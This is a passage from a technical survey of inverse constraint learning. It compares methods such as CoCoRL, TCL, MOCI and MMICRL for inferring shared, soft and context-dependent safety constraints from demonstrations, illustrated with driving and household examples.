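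In the driving tests, CoCoRL also had a fallback controller that makes the car stand still when the learner has no acceptable driving policy. This is sensible, but the demonstrations do not show that standing still is safe. In the example of the three drivers, a parked car has a speed of zero, which puts it outside the triangle wherever the other cars are. The designers assume from their own knowledge that standing still is safe, and on a fast road that assumption would be false.

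The comparison also included an idealised form of imitation learning, in which the agent copies what the demonstrators did. Copying a safe demonstrator is safe in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, so a learned constraint seems to add nothing there for a goal that someone has already demonstrated. The constraint can help when the environment changes. Driving habits that kept a safe distance among defensive cars may not do so among aggressive ones, because the same actions now lead to different feature expectations. An agent that has learned the constraint can look for new actions that bring the distance back within the limits.

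### Is the learner only replaying old behaviour?

Kim and colleagues, who developed their game at the same time, call CoCoRL elegant but object that its learner "cannot meaningfully generalize". The learner can only follow some combination of the demonstrated behaviours, so it may do very badly on a new task.

If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the objection is right. Suppose a new passenger's reward is twice the speed minus the closeness. The three drivers score 0.3, 1.0 and 0.1. Every policy in the triangle scores a weighted average of these numbers, so none can beat 1.0, and the learner may as well copy the second driver. The town's rules, x ≤ 0.7 and y ≤ 0.6, would allow a policy at (0.7, 0.1), which would score 1.3 if the car can manage it, but the learner will never try it because it lies outside the triangle.

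The maximality theorem answers this objection. The recordings fit a speed limit of 0.65 just as well as one of 0.7, so a learner that moved to (0.7, 0.1) might exceed the limit. Kim and colleagues' learner can go beyond the demonstrations because it is given each demonstrator's reward and a set of candidate constraints that contains the true one. If the second driver were known to want to go as fast as possible, going no faster than 0.6 would suggest a limit there. Without the rewards, a learner can't distinguish a speed limit from a driver's lack of hurry. The limitation therefore comes more from not knowing the goals than from a flaw in CoCoRL, and it is severe when there are few demonstrations.

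The word "replay" is also too strong, because behaviour only has to match the demonstrations' feature expectations, which many different ways of acting can share. Lindner and colleagues learned the driving constraints from only four hand-picked features. A car that goes straight can have the same averages on such features as cars that turn. If they had included a feature for going straight, every demonstration would have scored zero on it, and the learned constraints would have forbidden going straight. The constraints therefore generalise to a new direction because the features leave direction out.

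### What the features leave out

Each feature left off the list gives the agent more freedom, but the designer is responsible for making sure it is safe to omit. The safety theorem holds only if the true costs are linear in the remaining features. If the town also has a rule about stopping for pedestrians and no feature records whether the agent stops, a policy well inside the triangle can still run people over.

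A subtler failure can occur even when the list of features seems complete. Suppose the three drivers speed up only on empty roads, so none of them is ever fast and close to another car at the same moment. Another policy could have the same average speed and closeness but go fast when other cars are near. CoCoRL would accept it, because a cost that depends on the combination is not a weighted sum of speed and closeness. Adding the product of the two as a third feature would prevent this, because all three drivers, and therefore every policy in the hull, would score zero on it.

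Adding features as a precaution makes the learner refuse more, because the hull gets thinner relative to the space around it (with *d* features, any *d* points or fewer lie in a flat slice with no volume). It also makes the hull's faces hard to compute. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) gives the running time of Quickhull as growing like N^⌊d/2⌋ for N points. For 200 demonstrations, that is 40,000 with four features and about 10²³ with twenty. A learner can test whether a point is in the hull without finding the faces, by using a linear program to search for suitable weights λᵢ, but it then has no list of constraints that an ordinary algorithm could use or a person could read.

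Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked on CoCoRL, use a different method for language models, whose internal states have too many dimensions for Quickhull and no obvious features to pick by hand. They still use a safe region with flat faces, but learn both the faces and the features from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Training aims to put every safe example on the permitted side of all the faces and every unsafe one on the wrong side of at least one. If the model's internal state is outside the region, the method moves it back inside before the model produces the next word. In tests on three models, attacks meant to provoke harmful answers succeeded much less often with this method than with most rival defences, and the models lost no general knowledge.

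A hull of safe demonstrations contains only safe mixtures, provided the features are right. Fitting a boundary to labels loses this guarantee, because the boundary can classify an unsafe case as safe. The learned regions had a test accuracy of 84% to 91% across three models, and an ordinary neural network of the same size did better on all three, with 88% to 97%. The method also needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which are easy to collect as text but much harder to collect on a road.

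## Inferring goals and shared constraints together

CoCoRL works without knowing anyone's goals, but its learner can only recombine what people have already done. A learner that inferred the goals along with the constraint could also learn from the shortcuts people don't take. But a goal and a constraint can each explain the same behaviour. If nobody in a household walks on the carpet, there may be a rule against it, or they may all dislike how it feels underfoot. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives this ambiguity as its reason for assuming that the learner already knows the reward.

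Recordings of many errands are not enough to tell whether people avoid the carpet because they dislike it or because they are obeying a rule. Either way, they avoid it on the way to the front door, the washing line and the bins.

### A dislike worth three units

Suppose crossing the carpet bothers everyone as much as losing 3 units of reward. Then whether they cross depends on how much the shortcut saves.

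| Reason for avoiding the carpet | Shortcut saves 1 | Shortcut saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike worth 3 | go round | cross |
| Hard rule | go round | go round |

We can't answer the question from even a thousand recorded errands if each offers a saving of about 1, no matter how many different goals they have. The errands need to vary in the size of the saving as well as in their goals.

For people who do not always choose the best option, we can calculate how much each recording contributes. In the model of imperfect choice that Scobee and Sastry use, with β = 1, someone who dislikes the carpet by *w* units and would save *s* units crosses with probability

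1 / (1 + exp(w − s)).

With w = 3, the probability of crossing is 12% when the saving is 1 and 88% when it is 5. Under a hard rule it is zero in both cases, so one recording of someone crossing rules out the hard rule. A single recording of someone going round despite a saving of 5 is 8.4 times as likely under the rule as under the dislike. It takes 17 recordings of someone going round at a saving of 1 to provide as much evidence.

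Under a soft constraint that lets people cross on at most one trip in five, they will cross on one trip in five whether the saving is 1 or 5, because in both cases they would like to cross more often. A crossing rate that stays level as the saving grows therefore suggests a limit rather than a dislike of crossing, which would make the rate rise.

No set of recordings can prove that a rule is absolute rather than a strong preference. If people pass up a saving of 5 to follow a rule, any penalty they attach to breaking it is probably greater than 5, but it could be 6 or 30. The difference matters when a robot later has more to gain from breaking the rule than the people in the recordings did. Yue and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids, where the expert obeyed a hard constraint and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. After learning, they raised the goal's reward to 2, 7,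 7 and 15 in the four grids and made the agent's moves less reliable. Agents with learned penalties entered forbidden cells, while agents with learned constraints stayed out and eventually matched the expert's reward.

When the goals are unknown, the learner also has to infer the stakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a constraint can hide them, so the learner has to infer them from choices that the constraint does not affect, such as how far the same person will walk to stay out of the rain. The learner also needs some assumption about what belongs to the goal and what belongs to the constraint.

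### Subtracting the task from a learned reward

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, make that assumption by choosing features for the task by hand. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), learns one reward that explains everything the expert does. It then explains as much of the behaviour as it can with the task features and treats the remainder as the constraint:

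total reward = task reward + remainder.

1. The designer lists the features that describe the task, such as the distance to the goal.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a total reward and a policy that behaves like the expert.
3. The algorithm looks for a task reward, built only from the listed features, whose own policy is as close as possible to the policy from the second step. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices of action.
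4. It subtracts the task reward from the total. The remainder with its sign reversed is the cost function.
5. For a new task, the user supplies a new task reward. The robot maximises it while keeping the cost below a threshold, which is the highest cost of any step in the recordings.

The algorithm carries out the second and third steps together, adjusting both rewards as it learns.

In the household, the total reward might be 10 for reaching the door, −1 for each metre walked and −3 for crossing the carpet. If the task features cover only the goal and the distance, the remainder is the −3 for crossing the carpet. If the designer had also listed the carpet as a task feature, the remainder would be zero and the robot would learn no constraint.

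The remainder contains whatever the task features cannot express, including a shared dislike. The fifth step turns that dislike into a limit. Nobody in the recordings steps on the carpet, so the threshold is zero, and in a new task the multiplier rises until the robot stays off the carpet. The robot would go around it even when crossing would save 5, although the people it learned from would cross. TCL can remove the parts of a reward that belong to one task, but the designer has to know that what remains is a rule.

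Jang and colleagues tested how well the remainder transfers in three simulated tasks:

- carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees;
- following a curved wall within a narrow range of distances;
- wiping a curved surface while pressing hard enough.

The training data contained 32 demonstrations of each task, produced by a policy trained with the true constraint. The tray demonstrations all used a bar-shaped object. The test covered 6,000 situations with three types of object. Half of the situations had starts and goals like those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases, and with new objects its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. It had the lowest rate of violations in new surroundings on all three tasks.

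Four of the five methods in the comparison started from a known task reward, while TCL was given only the features. Three of the five, including Gaurav and colleagues' method, performed similarly when starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suggest that the constraints these methods learned still contained parts of the original task. A separate test on 100 simulated reaching problems supports this. The costs that TCL learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward, whereas the other methods' costs were strongly correlated with it.

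The researchers also ran TCL on a real robot arm. TCL learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the arm then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In a second test, the arm moved a ball along a curved wall using a policy trained in simulation. These runs show that the method can work on hardware, but they do not measure how often it fails.

None of these tests could distinguish an expert following a rule from one avoiding something it disliked, because the simulated experts were under a constraint and the new tasks changed the objects, routes and walls without offering a larger reward for breaking it.

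### Learning rewards and costs on two levels

A second approach gives the learner separate lists of features for the reward and the cost, and the learner infers the weights of both. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) does this with a bi-level method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The outer level sets weights for the cost features. The inner level then finds the reward weights that make a policy match the expert's average reward features and cost, while otherwise keeping its behaviour as varied as possible. The outer level then adjusts the cost weights to make the recordings more probable. Liu and Zhu designed the method for teams of agents whose recordings are spread over several learners, but the two levels work the same way with one learner.

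The inner problem is strictly convex because the reward and cost are weighted sums of fixed features, so it has a single best answer. Liu and Zhu (2023), in *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, later swapped the levels so that the outer problem learns the reward and the inner problem learns the cost. The reward can now be a neural network, but the cost has to stay linear because a non-linear cost can leave the problem ill-defined. They prove that, with a linear cost, every candidate reward has exactly one matching set of cost weights.

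More than one pair of reward and cost can still match the recordings. Suppose the carpet can count in both the reward and the cost, and the recordings imply a total penalty of 3. A dislike of 1 with a weighted cost of 2 produces the same behaviour as a dislike of 2 with a weighted cost of 1. Each dislike has exactly one matching cost, but the recordings do not determine the dislike. As in TCL, someone has to decide which features belong on which list. The outer problem is also not convex, so the 2022 method is only guaranteed to approach a point where small changes to the cost weights bring no improvement.

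In the 2022 experiments, three simulated experts crossed a 9-by-9 grid while avoiding obstacles and one another. From 100 recordings, and without being given the rewards, the learners found 82% of the true constraints and added no false ones. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, which was given the rewards, found 76% of the true constraints, but 18% of the constraints it returned were false. A version of the greedy search adapted to unpredictable moves found 88%, and 9% of the constraints it returned were false.

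The learned rewards were less accurate. The learned reward weights differed from the true ones by about 75% of the length of the true weight vector, compared with 100% if every weight were set to zero. Part of this error may be a harmless difference in scale. The agents still behaved much like the experts and rarely broke a constraint, so good behaviour in the original environment does not show that the learner has inferred the goals correctly.

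*Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) extends the idea to many tasks. The learner first uses related tasks to learn what rewards (on one level) and constraints (on the other) typically look like, then adapts both to a new task from a few demonstrations. Liu and Zhu also bound the error on an arbitrary new task. The inferred constraints start from what the tasks have in common but can differ between tasks.

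### Experts with different preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone obeys the same hard constraints but has different preferences. For example, some drivers want the shortest route and others a scenic one, but the same speed limits apply to both. The researchers hope eventually to apply their method, MOCI, to cancer treatment, where patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how they weigh longer survival against quality of life.

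The recordings do not come with labels, so the learner has to work out who wants what. MOCI assumes a fixed number *K* of expert types. Type *k* makes up a share πₖ of the recordings and has a vector of preference weights wₖ, which gives the value of each feature, such as grass or rock underfoot. The set *C* of forbidden states is the same for every type. The probability that a person of type *k* follows a path ξ, written P(ξ | C, wₖ), comes from Scobee and Sastry's model of imperfect choice. The reward of the path is now wₖ · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along it. The learner does not know a path's type, so it averages over the types:

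P(ξ) = Σₖ πₖ P(ξ | C, wₖ).

MOCI searches for the shares, weights and forbidden states that make the recordings most probable. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with hidden groups, which alternates between estimating the groups and fitting the model to them.

1. It starts with no forbidden states, random weights and equal shares.
2. For each recording, it estimates the probability that each type produced it. If a path has a probability of 0.06 for one type and 0.02 for the other, and the shares are equal, it belongs to the first type with a probability of 0.75.
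3. It sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. It adjusts each type's preference weights with inverse reinforcement learning. Each recording counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type, so the path in the example counts three times as much for the first type as for the second.
5. It lists the states that no expert visited and forbids the one that most increases the probability of all the recordings. It repeats this greedy step until the next ban would bring too small a gain.
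6. It returns to the second step until the fit stops improving.

Shah and colleagues describe a constraint as a state that, when banned, makes the recordings more likely for every type. This condition does little to prevent false constraints, because banning an unvisited state never makes the recordings less likely for any type. As in Scobee and Sastry's search, only the stopping threshold limits the number of bans.

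Modeling separate preferences should still help to find the right constraints. Suppose half the people love grass and the other half love rocks. A model with a single set of preferences has to value both a little, so it predicts routes that mix grass and rocks. If nobody takes such routes, the model can wrongly infer that a constraint forbids them. A model with two types of people would attribute the absence of these routes to preferences, since neither group has a reason to take them.

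### What separate preferences added

The main experiment used these two types of expert. Both types walked from the top-left corner to the bottom-right corner of a small grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary tiles, and neither could enter the water. The learner received 20 recordings, ten from each type, shuffled and unlabelled.

MOCI recovered the pattern of preferences, in which one group strongly favored grass and the other rocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for MLCI, an extension of Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, and 0.36 for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each cell counts as either 0 or 1, these errors correspond to less than one wrong cell out of 25 for MOCI, about six for MLCI and nine for the third method.

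Shah and colleagues then ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed. They gave MOCI the same recordings but limited it to one type of expert, and repeated the comparison with 50 sets of recordings. In the table, precision is the share of learned bans that are correct, recall is the share of true forbidden cells the method found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

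| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
| Precision | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| Recall | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| F1 | 0.891 ± 0.155 | 0.907 ± 0.129 |
| Log-likelihood per recording | −203.732 ± 0.146 | −203.699 ± 0.156 |

Modelling separate preferences did little to help recover constraints in this experiment. It raised F1 by 0.016, a small fraction of the variation in F1 between sets of recordings. Both versions used the same recordings, so comparing them set by set might reveal a small but consistent advantage. However, Shah and colleagues claim statistical significance only for the gain in log-likelihood. That gain was 0.033 per recording, less than the 0.05 that the algorithm required in this test before banning a cell.

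The one-type version also has almost the same error as the 0.027 in the main comparison, so MOCI's large advantage over the two earlier methods must come mostly from something other than separate preferences. It may arise because MOCI learns its reward weights from the recordings, while the earlier methods take the reward as given.

The low threshold may explain why the second type made so little difference. If the model predicts that a share *p* of people will pass through a cell and nobody does, banning the cell gains −ln(1 − p) per recording. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm bans any unvisited cell where *p* is above about 5%. Suppose two types would use a cell 50% and 2% of the time, and a single compromise type would use it 20% of the time. The gain is about 0.36 with two types and 0.22 with one. Both are above the threshold, so both versions ban the cell.

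### Water, unvisited cells and the number of types

The experiment does not test whether MOCI can tell a shared dislike from a shared rule, because the simulated experts disliked water and the grid also made it impassable. MOCI learned negative weights on water for both types and also banned the water cells.

When only one explanation is true, the result can depend on how long the algorithm trains. No recording contains water, so making its weight more negative always makes the recordings more probable. Suppose a route through water would save 1 unit, and the weight has reached −3 when the search for bans begins. The model predicts that 12% of people will take that route, and adding a ban gains 0.13, well above the threshold of 0.05. If training has already pushed the weight to −5, the model predicts that only 2% will take it, and the gain of 0.02 is too small for a ban. The robot would treat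 a real rule as a strong dislike and go through the water to save 8 units. This mistake would be less likely if crossing the water would have saved people more in the recordings, because the model would predict more crossings.

MOCI also produced false constraints in cells that nobody had visited. On a 6-by-6 grid, it correctly marked all the water but also marked several ordinary tiles, including one near the top right that was not on anyone's way. Some such errors are likely with 20 recordings and a threshold of 0.05. Even if the model correctly predicts that people use a cell 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of the recordings includes it.

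False constraints became less common with more recordings and slightly more common when Shah and colleagues enlarged the grid without adding recordings. Of the four thresholds they tried, the highest, 2.0, produced the fewest false constraints. But at that threshold the algorithm bans a cell only if it predicted that more than 86% of people would pass through that cell, so it can easily miss real obstacles.

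The user also has to choose the number of types in advance, which is hard with real recordings. If there are too few, the model combines different people's preferences into one distorted set, and if there are too many, it splits a single group into duplicates. Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed number with a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that estimates the number of groups from the data. In their ablation, using the wrong number did little harm to the learned constraints. The error would matter more for a robot that acts on someone's behalf, since a model with one type cannot represent both the person who wants grass and the person who wants rocks.

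All types share one set of constraints, however many the user chooses, so MOCI cannot represent a case where one group is allowed to enter the water and another is not.

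## Constraints that hold only in some contexts

A town may allow cars but not trucks in a lane, and a household may let people walk on a carpet only when the carpet is dry. A single list of forbidden places cannot express either rule. We need a cost function with a third argument, c(s, a, z), where the context *z* is whatever else the rule depends on, such as the type of vehicle, whether the carpet is dry, or the stage of the task. The threshold ε(z) may also depend on the context.

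A context-dependent constraint becomes a shared one if the state includes the context. With the enlarged state s̃ = (s, z), *c* is an ordinary function of s̃ and *a*, and it is the same function in every task. Soft limits need a separate ceiling on expected cost for each context. A single ceiling bounds only the average over all contexts, so an agent could concentrate its violations in one context, such as rainy days.

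In Liu and colleagues' highway example, *s* would contain the cars' positions and speeds, and *z* the weather and traffic density. This works only if the recordings include *z*.

### A carpet that is sometimes wet

The earlier example had three routes for carrying the post, with rewards of −2 for the carpet, −3 for the hallway and −4 for the garden. A leaking window now wets the carpet whenever it rains, and the household's rule is to keep off the carpet while it is wet. People take the carpet on dry days and the hallway on rainy ones. It rains on one day in five, and the recordings do not include the weather.

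Scobee and Sastry's search and both versions of Kim and colleagues' algorithm let the robot walk on the wet carpet. Scobee and Sastry's search cannot ban the carpet, because a ban would give every dry-day recording a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues' formal algorithm filters out every candidate that penalises only the carpet. In their practical version, when the robot always crosses the carpet and experts cross it 80% of the time, the carpet's average label is (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11, well below the cut-off of 0.5.

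This problem is the opposite of the usual excess of caution, which Kim and colleagues correct with varied demonstrations. Here, varied demonstrations can cause the problem, because one dry-day crossing is enough to lift the ban. The more days the household records, the more likely the data are to include one.

Whether the designer notices the problem depends on the method. In the integer program of Chou and colleagues, the dry-day recordings fix all the carpet's cells at 0, while the rainy-day ones require at least one of them to be 1, so the program has no solution. The designer can then see that something is wrong, though the cause could also be an expert who took the hallway for no reason. With the model of imperfect choice, the designer gets no such warning. With β = 1 and no bans, the model predicts that people take the carpet on 67% of trips and the hallway on 24%, so the recorded shares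 of 80% and 20% look like ordinary human inconsistency.

A learner of soft constraints would fit the data even better by concluding that people may cross on up to 80% of trips. The robot could then use that allowance to cross when it rains. Offering people a larger saving would not expose the error, because they would still cross on dry days and go round on wet ones. The crossing rate would stay the same, just as it does under a real soft constraint.

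If the recordings do include the weather, the learner can ban the combination of carpet and rain. In Scobee and Sastry's search, this ban raises the log-likelihood of each rainy-day recording by 1.09. But the search compares its threshold with the average gain over all recordings. With rain on one day in five, the average gain is 0.22, above their threshold of 0.1. With rain on one day in twenty, it is 0.055, so the search stops before it finds the rule.

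Letting the rules depend on the weather also brings back some of the excess caution. The household crosses the garden to fetch the washing, which shows that the garden is safe. But nobody hangs out washing in the rain, so once the learner treats rainy days separately, it has no evidence that the garden is safe on those days and may ban crossing it. A designer who knows that rain matters for the carpet but not for the garden can avoid this by letting only the carpet rule depend on the weather.

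### The price of adding context

The number of tasks required by Kim and colleagues' statistical bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. With 100 cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of forbidden cells, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69. Ten yes-or-no context variables have 1,024 combinations. If each combination may have its own set of forbidden cells, the logarithm rises to about 71,000. The table gives the number of tasks sufficient for 95% confidence and an error of 0.1 per step.

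| What the rule for a cell may depend on | Logarithm of the number of candidates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 69 | about 14,600 |
| Wetness | 139 | about 28,500 |
| One of ten variables, the same for all cells, but nobody knows which | 141 | about 28,900 |
| Any combination of the ten variables | about 71,000 | about 14.2 million |

These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary. Comparing them shows that the large increase comes from letting all ten variables interact freely, since not knowing which variable matters barely raises them.

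A designer can therefore greatly reduce how many numbers must be learned by assuming a simple form for the rule. For merging onto a highway, two kinds of weather, ten speeds and ten levels of traffic would require 200 separate minimum gaps. A formula that starts from a basic gap and adds an amount for each of the three conditions has only four unknown numbers. But this formula adds the same distance for rain at every speed, so it would be wrong if rain mattered much more at high speed than at low speed.

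More variables also produce more coincidences. Suppose there is no rule about the carpet, and people avoid it on a third of trips, as the model with β = 1 predicts. If the radio was on during four of the recorded trips, there is a 1.3% chance that people avoided the carpet on all four, which would look like a rule. With ten unrelated variables of this kind, the chance of at least one such pattern is about 12%.

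The bound limits only an average over tasks, so it does not guarantee good results in rare contexts. The designer therefore has to decide which of these contexts to record separately.

### Contexts that people label

The simplest way to get context is to have a person write it down. Mronga and Kirchner (2020) taught a two-armed robot this way in *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation*. Unlike this report, they use "task constraint" to mean a target for how two parts should move relative to each other, together with a weight for how closely the robot should follow it. A low weight leaves the robot free to deviate, and even a high weight does not forbid deviation.

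1. The user chooses the coordinate frames that matter, here the robot's base and its two grippers.
2. The user guides the arms by hand through the task ten times in each context and labels the context. A label might record that the object is 0.3 metres wide, that the robot may tilt it and that only the left arm is in use.
3. The learner fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the contexts, positions and velocities together.
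4. For a given context, the model predicts the motion step by step. It gives each quantity *j* the weight 1 − σⱼ²/σ̄², where σⱼ² is the variance of that quantity and σ̄² is the largest variance of any.

The last step assumes that people are consistent about what matters. When they polish a table, their hands wander over the surface but stay the same distance from it, so the distance gets a high weight. When a robot and a person carried a bulky object together, the weight on the object's angle stayed high if tilting was not allowed, but dropped during the motion if it was. The robot could then tilt the object for another purpose, such as avoiding a collision.

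Unlike looking for rewards that people passed up, this kind of inference needs no reward function, but it cannot distinguish a rule from a habit. If everyone puts the cup down in the same spot, the spot looks important. Mronga and Kirchner recommend varying everything the constraint leaves free as much as possible, which demonstrators can do only if they know the constraint.

Mronga and Kirchner's experiments covered three tasks, with 14, 6 and 3 contexts. The first task, turning an object by 90 degrees, provided the strictest test of new contexts. After training on objects 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres wide, the robot could handle widths in between. It also learned to turn an object anticlockwise with both arms after seeing clockwise turns with both arms and turns in both directions with one arm. When they held out the two-armed contexts one at a time, the predicted motion differed from the average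 demonstration by about 2 centimetres.

That accuracy is good enough for turning a panel, but it measures how well the robot reproduces a motion, not how often it breaks a rule. The successful tests also combined or interpolated between conditions in the model's training data. Interpolation makes sense for the width of an object, but a floor halfway between "allowed" and "forbidden" has no obvious meaning.

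Mronga and Kirchner also compared their learned weights with strict priorities estimated from the same demonstrations. Under strict priorities, a lower-ranked target may not disturb a higher-ranked one. The learned weights gave smaller errors. The robot had to control 18 quantities with only 14 joints, so it could not meet every target, and under the strict ranking it tracked the lowest-ranked targets badly. Part of the difference in error may come from the data, since the researchers had not designed the demonstrations to reveal a ranking.

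The method depends on the user's choices and labels. The model has 18 position variables with three coordinate frames and would have 270 with ten. In the printed list of contexts, the left-arm and right-arm versions of the carrying task have identical labels. This may be a misprint, but a model trained on those labels could not distinguish them. Mronga and Kirchner name automatic context recognition as the next step.

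### Types of expert that nobody labelled

Trucks need longer gaps than cars, but recordings of traffic may not show which vehicles are trucks. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat the type of expert as a hidden context. Their iterative method, MMICRL, sorts the recordings by type of expert and learns a constraint for each type.

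1. It estimates, for each type, how often that type takes each action in each state. It makes these estimates from runs of the learner's own policies, one for each type.
2. It assigns every recording to the type under which the whole recording is most probable.
3. For each type, it learns which actions are permissible by comparing that type's recordings with what the learner's policy does.
4. It trains a policy for each type under that type's constraint, with a bonus for behaving like its own type and unlike the others.

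Sorting whole recordings matters because a truck and a car often do the same thing at any given moment. Suppose each step of a recording is just 1.1 times as probable for a truck as for a car. A single step then gives a 52% probability that the vehicle is a truck. Over fifty steps, the ratio grows to 117 and the probability to 99%. The approach is supported by a theorem that two different policies always have different occupancy measures, but the theorem concerns exact long-run frequencies, and a short recording gives only a rough estimate of them.

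Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types, with limits on opposite sides of the starting area. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each type broke its limit. The first method in the table learned one constraint for both types, and the second sorted individual steps instead of whole recordings.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | Sorting single steps | MMICRL |
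|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100 / 50 | 25 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant | 0 / 67 | 34 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Swimmer | 79 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 55 / 28 |
| Walker | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 31 / 25 |

MMICRL had the lowest average violation rate on every robot, but the swimmer and the walker still broke their limits often. The results come from only three random seeds and vary widely between them. The choice of bonus in the fourth step mattered, since with a simpler bonus based directly on the estimated probability of the type, the half-cheetah broke its limits in about a third of runs.

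The method can recover from sorting errors. In one test, Qiao and colleagues gave a fifth of the recordings random labels in the first round, and this had little effect on final performance. They also tried the method in a simulator built from recordings of German highways, where one group of cars kept at least 20 metres from other cars and another kept at least 40. The policies for the first group always kept their required distance, and those for the second mostly did. The researchers call these results preliminary.

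Sorting recordings by behaviour does not explain why the behaviour differs. On the highway, a method meant to separate two types of driver could easily separate dry days from wet days instead. In the household, it would split the recordings into people who cross the carpet and people who take the hallway, although they are the same people on different days.

The robot then has two good constraints but cannot determine which applies on a given day. For a truck, the relevant context is the vehicle type, which is already known. For the carpet, someone has to compare the two groups with weather records and link the difference to a sensor reading. Until then, the only safe choice is to obey both constraints, which means never crossing the carpet.

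MMICRL also assumes that all the experts pursue the same reward, so it attributes their differences to constraints. MOCI assumes instead that the experts share the same constraints and differ in their preferences. If one group of drivers keeps a distance of 40 metres because they like a quiet drive, MMICRL will interpret that preference as a constraint.

### Rules for one stage of a task

A constraint can also apply during only part of a demonstration. Someone watering a plant keeps the glass upright on the way to the pot, then tilts it to pour. Every recording contains a tilted glass, so a learner that fits one rule to the whole task will permit tilting everywhere, the same mistake as in the wet carpet example.

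Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent a constraint that is active in only one section of a demonstration. Their model addresses such cases and infers the goals and constraints together. It is nonparametric, which means that the data help determine how many components it has, so the user need not fix the number in advance. They demonstrated the model on two tasks in which a robot arm used tools. Their examples of constraints include keeping a tool aligned with an axis or an object, and keeping a force within limits.

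The learner has to find out where a rule applies as well as what it is, which gives it another way to infer false constraints. In a short enough section of a demonstration, something will always stay constant by chance. If a robot tracks 20 independent quantities, and each has a 5% chance of hardly changing during a given section, at least one will look constrained in about 64% of sections. Demonstrations with different starting points and objects help, because a coincidence is unlikely to recur in all of them.

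### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules apply only depending on what the agent has already done. Cho and colleagues' temporal-logic method can learn such rules, like the rule that the agent must avoid the blue area until it has reached the green one.

The method translates such a rule into a small machine with a few modes. The rule about the blue and green areas needs three: green not yet reached, green reached, and rule broken. The mode may change each time the robot moves to a new position. The enlarged state combines the robot's ordinary state with the current mode, and entering the blue area is penalized only in the first mode. The robot needs no sensor or label for the context because it can compute the context from where it has been. But the number of modes can grow quickly. A rule that depends on which of ten places the robot has already visited needs up to 1,024 modes, one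 for each combination of visited and unvisited places.

The number of possible rules also grows. The search starts from simple formulas about one or two of the numbers that describe the state. With *k* such numbers, there are 6*k* + 8*k*² of these formulas. The navigation task has 10 numbers and therefore 860 formulas, while fitting a peg into a hole has 22 numbers and 4,004 formulas. The learner must also fit thresholds for each formula, and the search then combines formulas into longer ones. Cho and colleagues limit the search by starting from a subset of the state's numbers and penalising long formulas.

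Another test separates errors in the learned rule from errors in the robot's behaviour. It uses one learned rule for each task, keeps only the runs that obey that rule, and checks those runs against the true rule.

| True rule | Demonstrations | Runs that obeyed the learned rule but broke the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red always, and blue until green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
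| Press on the surface between two points, and nowhere else | 100 | 0% |
| Keep the peg in contact while tilting and inserting it | 100 | 11.2% |

For the peg, the 11.2% figure leaves out the robot's own failures to obey the learned rule. When those failures also counted, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule. This supports Cho and colleagues' explanation that softening the constraint in training caused many of the violations. The comparison is rough because the 11.2% comes from a single example, while the 63.3% is an average over several learned rules.

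When the game of Kim and colleagues was given the same features but no memory, its policies earned high rewards on the pressing and peg tasks but often broke the rules. Cho and colleagues describe this behaviour as unconstrained. In the peg task, we would expect a constraint that leaves out this kind of context to permit unsafe behaviour. But the pressing rule, at least as Cho and colleagues describe it in words, depends only on the roller's position and force, which are both in the state, so the missing memory may not fully explain the violations there.

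### Adapting to a new context from one demonstration

In the last approach, the learner prepares a constraint in advance. When conditions change, someone demonstrates the task again, and the learner adjusts the constraint without a description of the context. Liu and Zhu do this with meta-learning, which means learning from many related tasks how to learn a new one quickly.

The learner keeps two sets of starting values, θ for the reward and ω for the cost. Given a few demonstrations of a task, it adapts each set differently.

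- It moves the reward's values one step from θ in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable.
- It looks for the cost values η that best explain the demonstrations, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖η − ω‖² for moving away from ω.

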